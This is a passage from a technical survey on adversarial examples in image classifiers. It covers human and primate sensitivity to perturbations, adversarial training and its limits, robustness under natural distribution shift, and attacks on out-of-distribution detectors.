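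People may have made some of these choices using crude cues, such as an orange-yellow blob looking more like a bagel than a pinwheel. In a second experiment, Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the network's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for the bagel. People still favoured the top-ranked label for 71% of the images. When people could choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% by chance.

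They also tested small perturbations of real objects, using 100 altered handwritten digits that a network misclassified. Participants had to guess the network's answer and could not choose the original digit. They did better than chance on 73% of the images. This means that once people rule out the digit they see, their next guess often matches the network's answer, not that the altered digits fooled them.

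In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues argue that agreement between people and networks is weak, varies greatly between people and images, and mostly reflects educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images, the alternative labels and the algorithm that generated the images, agreement fell to near chance. People seldom agreed even with labels that several networks had given confidently, especially when the other options shared the image's superficial features. Zhou and Firestone's results are therefore evidence that people can use some of the cues in these images, but not that they would classify the images as networks do.

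### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested people with perturbations as small as those used against networks, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. They again used a group of networks to generate the perturbations. Participants viewed two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The original object was equally visible in both, so participants couldn't base their choice on it.

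In one experiment, 389 people compared two versions of an image, one altered to look more like its true class to the networks and the other to look less like it. In another, 396 people compared a version perturbed towards a wrong class with a version that had the mirror image of that perturbation. In a third, 389 people compared two versions perturbed towards different wrong classes. Participants might see two versions of a picture of an omelette, for instance, and have to say which looked more like a cat.

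In all three experiments, people favoured the version that the networks predicted. Averaged over the budgets, the bias was between 3 and 5 percentage points in the first experiment and between 5 and 7 in the other two. The bias grew with the budget, but even a budget of 2 steps had a reliable effect.

The third experiment is the most convincing. In the first, participants could have chosen the sharper image, and in the second, the more distorted one. In the third, participants answered two different questions about the same pair of images, such as which looked more like a sheep and which more like a chair. Their choices changed with the question, which a general preference for one image can't explain.

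The perturbations affect people much less than they affect networks. At a budget of 2 steps, participants in the third experiment made the predicted choice on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%, nearly 18 times as far above chance. People also made few errors when they only had to name the object, even at 16 steps.

These results fit the theory that perturbations contain features that predict the label. If perturbations contained only the quirks of particular networks, they should not push people towards the intended class. The results also qualify the claim that people can't see these features, since human vision seems to register them faintly and give them very little weight. Veerabadran and colleagues likewise attribute the shared bias to subtle statistics of natural images. They found similar biases with perturbations from convolutional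 networks and from transformers, which process images very differently, and this is further evidence that the exact architecture isn't responsible. But when 396 people compared the two kinds directly, they tended to choose the transformers' perturbations, which followed the edges in the images more closely.

### Attacks on a monkey's visual cortex

All these perturbations were designed for networks and then shown to people, so they may greatly underestimate what an attack designed for a brain could do. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closer to such an attack in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects. The electrode at each site picked up the combined activity of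 several neurons.

Guo and colleagues couldn't calculate a gradient for the neurons either, so they trained a network to imitate them. Each day, they ran PGD on this model to find perturbations that should raise or lower the activity at each site. They showed the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each, counted the resulting electrical impulses, and retrained the model on the results. The attacks improved over six days. The change in neural activity caused by a perturbation of L2 length 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

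For a perturbation budget ε, they measured a site's sensitivity as

average over images of [ largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| with ‖δ‖ < ε ] / σ

where r is the site's response and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered images. Dividing by σ lets us compare neurons with the units of a network. A sensitivity of 1 means that the attack changes the response by as much as it typically varies from one photograph to another.

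The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in the last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites' true sensitivity can only be higher than measured, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model of the neurons, while the attacks on the networks used exact gradients.

Small perturbations could also override a site's preference for certain objects. Guo and colleagues altered images from the category to which a site responded least in order to increase its response. At 17 sites, an average L2 perturbation of 4.0 was enough to match the response to the site's preferred category. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is a typical change of less than 3 steps out of 255 per pixel value. With an L2 perturbation of 10, the altered images produced 310 impulses per second on average, compared with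 216 for the preferred category, although they usually didn't look like that category.

People can hardly see the smallest of these perturbations. Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether two images shown in quick succession were identical. For perturbations of length 1, participants answered correctly 51% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They were right 97.4% of the time when the images were obviously different, so they were paying attention.

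The experiment shows that parts of a primate's visual system respond strongly to tiny, well-chosen changes in an image. It doesn't show that the monkey misperceived anything, because its only task was to keep its eyes on the screen. An adversarial example has to change a classification, and a brain probably bases its classifications on many neurons. An attack on one site may leave most of the others nearly unchanged, and later areas may correct the error. Guo and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that primates may be less robust than we assume. They propose testing this by repeatedly refining attacks against people's choices, as they did with the neurons' responses.

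## What adversarial training changes in a representation

Ordinary training measures the loss only at the training images, so it doesn't directly limit how the network responds to nearby images. Adversarial training measures the loss at perturbed copies instead, which in effect extends the training distribution to every input within a set distance, or budget, of each example. With a budget of 8/255, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so one photograph has as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed versions. No algorithm can train on all of them, so adversarial training searches for the version with the highest loss.

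### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training distribution. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss is the one the attacker achieves. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, one training step runs as follows:

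1. Take a batch of images and add a random perturbation within 8/255 to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

Each update changes which perturbations do harm, so the next step needs a new search. Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem from optimisation justifies this for smooth functions if the search finds the true maximum. ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD may not find the true maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

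In the earlier example with two training points and 3,050 unconstrained directions, searching for the worst perturbation raises the loss far more than adding random noise does. The weight on x₁ is 1, and the weights on the unconstrained directions all have size 0.1. At the example labelled +1, the score is 1 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.313. If every input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically changes by 0.18 in either direction, and the average loss rises only to 0.316. The worst choice of signs lowers the score by 0.0314 × (1 + 305), or 9.6, which raises the loss to 8.6.

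Nearly all of this increase comes from the leftover weights, so gradient descent on the worst-case loss shrinks them. At a learning rate of 0.1, they fall close to zero in fewer than 200 steps, and the distance to the decision boundary rises from 0.18 to nearly 1. Ordinary training needed about 220,000 steps at the same rate to reach a distance of 0.88.

Adversarial training can fail completely when its search for perturbations is weak. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with the single-step fast gradient sign method had a robust accuracy of 61.58% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. At 16/255, clean accuracy was 74.61% but robust accuracy was 0%. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure and explained that a one-step attack produces a very restricted set of perturbations, to which the network can overfit.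 When the budget is small, the loss is often linear enough for one step to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

### Current robust accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% clean accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard. The next table lists the most robust network in each category that Bunzel compiled from RobustBench in July 2026. Its last column shows how much clean accuracy robust networks lose on average compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

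| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network's clean accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

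The ImageNet figure is probably not the highest published. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang et al. (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection, and reported beating the previous L-infinity record by 11.4 points. If that record was 59.56%, the best figure before MeanSparse (described below), their network reached about 71%.

### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

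CIFAR-10 is a small dataset, so its remaining 25% of failures might seem to need only a larger network and more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generative models. They then fitted formulas such as

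L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. According to the fit, network and dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, so a hundred times as much computation should buy a network about ten times as large and about ten times as many images.

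An earlier record holder had 267 million parameters. The formulas predicted that a much smaller network trained on more images would be more robust for the same amount of computation. A network with 79 million parameters then reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of 73.71%.

But the fit predicts a ceiling near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Reaching their estimate of human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network needed a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes the same family of networks and the same training method.

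To explore what the ceiling might mean, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If people could recognise all 7,371 images that the network got right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues used these human answers, along with those of GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, to judge that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed their labelled class. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If an attacked image of a cat looks like a dog to everyone, it is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense, because "dog" may be the better label. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and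 the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

The match between 90.46% and the ceiling could be a coincidence, because three raters from one team are a small sample and nobody optimised the perturbations against them. But their mistakes show that some perturbations within 8/255 change what a small image appears to show. This undermines the assumption that perturbations within the budget never alter the true label, and makes 100% the wrong target for this benchmark.

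The CIFAR-10 record has since risen by only 1.57 points, and Bunzel found no RobustBench entry newer than 2024. The increase came from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which holds all four records in the table. The method freezes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation before each activation function that replaces values close to their training-set average with that average. Small variations around the average contribute little to clean accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them. The operation also has zero gradient in this range, which could hinder gradient-based attacks, so part of the gain might disappear under an attack designed for the method. AutoAttack's query-based component needs no gradient, which offers some protection against overestimating the gain.

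### Why robustness needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that training a robust classifier can require far more examples than training an accurate one. In their main model, each of the two classes has a Gaussian distribution, and the class means are opposite vectors.

Suppose each class mean has 10,000 coordinates of 1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with a single labelled example can use that example, multiplied by its label, as the weight vector of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but over 10,000 coordinates the noise largely cancels and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can exploit every noisy weight and reduce the accuracy to almost zero. Averaging ten such examples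 makes the weights less noisy and raises robust accuracy above 99%.

With 100 million coordinates and a noise level of 50, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but the same robust accuracy takes more than 500. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for any learning algorithm, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly in proportion to √d, where d is the number of coordinates, if the noise increases with the fourth root of d, as it does here.

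Extra data help with photographs as well as with Gaussian clouds. In late 2020, RobustBench listed two networks with the same architecture. The one trained without additional images had a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one trained with them reached 65.87%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record network on 500 million mostly synthetic samples, 10,000 times as many as the original training set contains.

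### Why robustness needs more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a requirement for the size of the network. They measured steepness by the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which a change in the input can be multiplied in the output. If the labels contain some noise, and a network with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions closely enough to fit part of that noise, then K must be at least about

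√(nd/p)

when the inputs have a length of about 1. The proof relies on concentration of measure. In d dimensions, the outputs of a function with Lipschitz constant K typically vary by only about K/√d across the data. The chance that one fixed function matches the noise in n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/K²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them can be expected to fit only if p is at least about nd/K².

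A smooth fit, with K around 1, needs about nd parameters. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each, so the network would need about 1.5 × 10⁸ parameters. With a quarter as many, K would have to be at least about 2. Fitting the labels alone takes only about n parameters, so the theorem helps explain why networks that fit their training data well still respond steeply to perturbations.

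The figure of 1.5 × 10⁸ is a rough guide at best. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and it assumes that the data are spread out in all d dimensions. If photographs of a class effectively have about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated, nd falls to one million. The figure is also not a threshold for robust accuracy on new images, since Bartoldson and colleagues' network has 79 million parameters, about half that number. Having enough parameters makes a smooth fit possible but does not guarantee that training will find one.

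Mądry and colleagues had already found that adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size. Separating boxes around the training points takes a more complicated boundary than separating the points themselves.

### Whether accuracy has to fall

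Every category in Bunzel's comparison loses clean accuracy on average, but this doesn't show whether the loss is avoidable. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem with weak and strong features, the loss follows from the distribution. For photographs, the evidence suggests that it is partly due to a lack of data. In 2020, training with additional images came with higher robust accuracy and higher clean accuracy (91.10% instead of 85.29%). If the loss came only from a conflict between clean and robust accuracy, more data would probably not improve both.

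The training objective itself may cause another part of the gap. Pang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the usual objective asks for constant predictions throughout the perturbation budget, even where the true class probabilities change. An ideal classifier, which would match those probabilities, would then do badly on the objective. Constant predictions would be wrong for the ambiguous images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. Bunzel concludes that newer methods have narrowed the gap but that it remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

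### Gradients that people can interpret

Tsipras and colleagues observed that the input gradients of ordinary networks look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks highlight edges and other visible parts of the object. The min-max objective has no term for human perception, so this difference needs an explanation.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute perceptually aligned gradients to off-manifold robustness. If a network responds less to changes off the data manifold than to changes along it, its gradient must lie mostly along the manifold. Changes in those directions turn one natural image into another, so they make sense to people. In the example with leftover weights, the share of the gradient's squared length along x₁ rises from 3% before adversarial training to nearly 100% once those weights are gone.

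Two further findings support this account. First, training with noise and penalising large gradients also produce more interpretable gradients. Neither method involves an attacker, but both make the network less sensitive off the manifold. Second, too much robustness makes the gradients less meaningful again. A very large perturbation budget also penalises responses along the manifold, so the network starts to ignore changes that matter for the label. As with other tests on photographs, the researchers had to estimate the manifold with a generative model.

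### Reconstruction and transfer to new tasks

Adversarial training also changes the hidden layers. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tried to recover an image from its hidden representation. They changed noise or an unrelated image until its representation matched, using the same kind of search that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robust dataset. With an adversarially trained network, the result resembled the original image, even for kinds of images absent from the training set, whereas with an ordinary network it looked nothing like the original. Increasing the activation of a single unit in the adversarially trained network also produced a recognisable pattern, such as stripes, without the extra constraints that researchers usually add to keep such images from turning into noise.

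Adversarial training reduces a network's response to faint changes in an image, so many such changes can't easily add up to give two very different images the same representation. Making one image's representation match the other's therefore requires changing visible features. These networks also tend to have class regions with fewer effective dimensions, and in some experiments they show less superposition.

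The features are also useful for other tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ImageNet networks to twelve other classification datasets. They tried both training only a new linear classifier on the fixed representation and continuing to train the whole network. Adversarially trained networks often did better than standard ones with both methods, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. More robustness wasn't always better, since the best perturbation budget varied from one dataset to another.

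The improvement in transfer is hard to explain if adversarial training only removes useful information. Non-robust features may help separate the thousand ImageNet classes but be of little use elsewhere, while features that are stable under perturbation may apply more widely. The experiments establish that transfer improves, but not which features produce the improvement.

### Other budgets and other norms

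Adversarial training searches for perturbations only within the chosen norm and budget, and protection weakens outside them. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy stayed high up to that budget and dropped sharply soon after it. They found that the first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which removes changes too small to cross the threshold but fails against larger ones. Thresholding suits the attack used in training, but it relies on most MNIST pixels being close to 0 or 1.

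Changing the norm has a similar effect. A perturbation at the usual L2 budget of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by about sixteen times the L-infinity budget of 8/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Training under either norm therefore leaves out some perturbations that the other allows. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a framework for testing robustness, ran attacks in three norms on ten networks from RobustBench's L-infinity list. It concludes that testing in several norms exposes worst-case failures that testing in one misses.

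Adversarial training against one type of attack partly protects against others. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) changed how networks process images in their first layers and how they are trained. These changes improved robustness to L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training, more than robustness to the L-infinity attacks that were. Wang et al. also reported record robustness in all three norms, with gains of 14.2 points for L2 and 12.9 for L1. These joint gains suggest that adversarial training does more than make networks resist one attack.

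### Where robust networks still disagree with people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust networks on images that are far from any training example but still contain something object-like. They used a generative model to make 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. One network might label an image "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and ten of them judged each image.

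Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images made so that it and another network would classify them differently. The average had to be 50%, because each answer agrees with exactly one of the two networks, but one network could still have matched people much better than the others, and none did. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time, so the disagreement between networks and people doesn't come from images that people found impossible to classify.

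Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. On average, these networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues propose that this is because adversarial training constrains a network only within the budget around natural images and does not directly constrain the class boundaries elsewhere.

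The study included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't measure whether adversarial training brought the boundaries closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to side with the adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Together with the reconstructed images and better transfer, that finding suggests that the benefits of adversarial training extend beyond the perturbation budget.

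Adversarial training therefore narrows the gap near the training data and moves much of the remaining gap farther away from it. Images within the perturbation budget of any of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images make up at most about one in 10³⁶¹³ of all possible images. The network still extrapolates to the rest, though from features that people can more often recognise.

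## What adversarial examples imply about unfamiliar inputs

Adversarial examples are a common reason for distrusting neural networks on inputs unlike their training data. The reasoning has four steps:

1. High test accuracy is evidence only about inputs like the training data.
2. Adversarial examples are errors very close to such data.
3. So the network's representation does not encode what makes the label true.
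4. So nobody should trust the network on unfamiliar inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that even classifiers with excellent test results do not learn the concepts that determine the correct label. They compared such a classifier to a "Potemkin village", a fake settlement that looks real only from the main road. An 8-bit image file discards brightness differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so if the classes are well separated, a change that small can't alter the correct label. A network that changes its answer in response must be relying on something other than the concepts that determine the label.

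### What test accuracy covers

The claim about test accuracy is correct as a statement about guarantees. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form of the bound for a network f that learns from a distribution D and then meets inputs from another distribution D′:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here acc is accuracy and d is a distance between distributions, such as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same set of inputs. If the test accuracy is 95% and the distance is 0.2, the accuracy in use could be from 75% to 100%. If a new camera leaves a faint trace on every picture and no training image has that trace, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any accuracy.

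The bound permits failure but doesn't predict it. The case for expecting failure therefore depends on what adversarial examples reveal about the representation.

### What nearby errors show about the representation

An adversarial attack finds the most harmful change to an input within a size limit, and an unfamiliar input is seldom the worst case. Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST that random noise did far less harm than an attack, even when the noise was many times larger.

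A systematic change can be harmless too. The earlier classifier has a score of 1 and leftover weights of 0.1 or −0.1 in 3,050 unconstrained directions. Suppose a new camera raises the input by 0.05 along each of these directions. The positive and negative weights mostly cancel, so the score typically moves by about 0.28 and the label stays the same. An attacker who chooses the sign of each 0.05 change can move the score by about 15. The camera would do similar damage only if the signs of its changes happened to line up with the signs of the weights.

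In the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a network learned to recognise unaltered photographs from adversarial perturbations. Some of the patterns that attacks exploit must therefore be real patterns in the data, although the people who labelled the images did not have them in mind.

Adversarial examples therefore support a weaker claim, that the representation encodes features besides those that make the label true. It may encode both kinds. Whether the network fails on an unfamiliar input then depends on whether the other features still indicate the correct label for that input.

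### Real patterns and artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, argues that some non-robust features may be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. In Buckner's view, the debate has overlooked this possibility, with critics treating non-robust features as noise and defenders treating them as real patterns in the data. The Doppler effect, for example, makes a train's horn seem to change pitch as the train passes. A naive listener could conclude that the horn itself had changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed.

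The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to machine learning. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up waves, and the sum overshoots near a sudden jump in the signal. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. It could help someone time the beats in a heartbeat recording, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could lead to a serious mistake.

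Other features may be real but unfamiliar to people. Many animals have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so they see contrasts in a bird's plumage that people can't. Buckner also speculates that networks may predict how proteins fold by using patterns people can't grasp, which are spread along the whole chain of amino acids.

Many features can fit the same training data but disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Buckner illustrates this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". Quine replied that evolution has shaped people to notice features that proved reliable for their ancestors. That gives some reason to trust the features people favor, but a network's tendency to use certain features has a different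 origin.

Buckner proposes sorting non-robust features into types and finding out which architectures and training settings produce each. He also recommends triangulation: applying many different methods to the same data and trusting features more if they recur. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained without labels. By Buckner's test, this counts against these features, though a network may also fail to use a real pattern that its training doesn't reward.

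### Accuracy under natural shifts

The most direct test of the conclusion about trust is to give networks unfamiliar, unaltered photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. The conditions with unaltered photographs included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

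A network can do better on shifted images simply because it is better overall, so Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary networks with the same acc₁ reach. They also measured relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a training method brings. Suppose a method lowers standard accuracy from 76% to 62% and shifted accuracy from 64% to 52%, while ordinary networks with 62% standard accuracy reach only 49% on the shifted images. Effective robustness is then 3 points and relative robustness is −12 points. The network holds up better than expected for its accuracy, but its user would still have been better off without the method.

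One test scored networks on their worst prediction among 20 neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people. On two video datasets, adversarially trained networks had positive effective robustness, averaging 6.7 and 4.9 points. Their relative robustness, which Taori and colleagues report for ResNet-50 networks, was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points.

On ImageNetV2, resistance to PGD attacks was almost unrelated to effective robustness, with a correlation of −0.05. If the errors that attacks find near the training data were also the main cause of errors on new photographs, networks that better resisted attacks should have made fewer errors on those photographs. ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, was a clear exception. One adversarially trained network gained 5.7 points on it over its ordinary counterpart.

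Only training on larger and more diverse data helped with several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images had no effective robustness. People do about equally well on the two test sets, so harder or mislabelled images do not explain the drop.

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared accuracy inside and outside the training distribution. They plotted both accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The models fell close to a straight line for many shifts. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

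| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set of the same kind | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new cameras, pre-trained networks | 0.881 | 66 |
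| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Accuracy can fall even when R² is high. If a shift lowers every model by 0.4 on the probit scale, 80% becomes 67% and 95% becomes 89%. But a representation that was only a façade should not produce such regular results. What the networks learn from the training distribution carries over to these shifts, with some loss of accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression fall on the same line, so deep networks showed no special weakness in these tests.

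Accuracy on familiar inputs does not always predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images, networks learn to find tumours in slides from some hospitals and are then tested on slides from another hospital with different staining and imaging. Networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one, so their accuracy on the familiar hospitals barely predicted which of them would work there.

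Higher test accuracy can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with nuisance features (features that carry no information about the label) are enough to make the correlation between the two accuracies negative. They also proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers under such a shift. As in the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin described, the classifier relies on irrelevant directions, so a shift along them increases its error even without an attacker.

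### Features that fail in fog

A predictive feature can still fail when the weather changes. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on filtered images. A network given only the highest spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail, reached 50% accuracy on images in which people could see almost nothing. Another network, given only the lowest frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and colour, exceeded 30% on images that looked like blobs of colour.

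Adding Gaussian noise to the training images and adversarial training both make a network less sensitive to fine detail. This helps when a corruption mainly affects fine detail, as noise and many kinds of blur do, but hurts when it affects broad areas of the image, as fog and reduced contrast do. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe contrast reduction, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

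Yin and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise that contained only the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the order reversed. But frequency doesn't fully explain the results. When they trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy on the densest fog corruption fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. Training with a varied set of image transformations improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

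Making a network robust to small perturbations changes which features it uses. The new features have their own weaknesses, so adversarial training does not protect against all kinds of unfamiliar inputs.

### Photographs that fool classifiers

Average accuracy on a natural shift can hide photographs that nearly every network misclassifies. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 of them in a dataset called ImageNet-A (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, removed every image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. Nobody perturbed these photographs, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

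A different network, DenseNet-121, labelled only about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with an estimated 90% for people. Many errors came from relying on the background or on a single property of the object. For example, networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Adversarial training didn't help. The adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 1.68%, compared with 2.17% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

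However, the 2% accuracy is a result of selection. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter and only 80 entered the dataset. The filter was also stricter than a normal test because it removed an image if the network recognised any one of ten crops. Taori and colleagues found that networks slightly more accurate than the ResNet-50 gained at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for every point gained on ImageNet. Part of the difficulty was therefore specific to the network used for filtering.

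Much larger networks have since closed most of this gap. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained to match images with text labelled about 93% of ImageNet-A correctly without further training on ImageNet. It scored about 85% on ImageNet and 80% on ImageNetV2. The photographs in ImageNet-A came from public websites, so some may be in the collections that such networks learn from. It is hard to say which photographs are still unfamiliar to a network trained on billions of web images.

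### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network that fails on unfamiliar inputs would be less dangerous if it could flag them. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so random scoring would give 50%.

The simplest detector treats low softmax confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. A better one uses the activations z in the last hidden layer. It calculates the mean μₖ of these activations for each training class, along with their shared covariance matrix Σ, and scores an image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

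minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the classes together.

Such detectors can work very well on ordinary images. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022), several scored above 99% at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are harder to tell apart because they contain similar pictures of different classes. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), Fort studied a large vision transformer that scored 97.98% on this task, compared with about 96% for people.

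Fort then moved the pixels of 128 CIFAR-10 images in small steps along the sign of the score's gradient, so that the detector would take them for CIFAR-100. No pixel value changed by more than 1/255:

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC, perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
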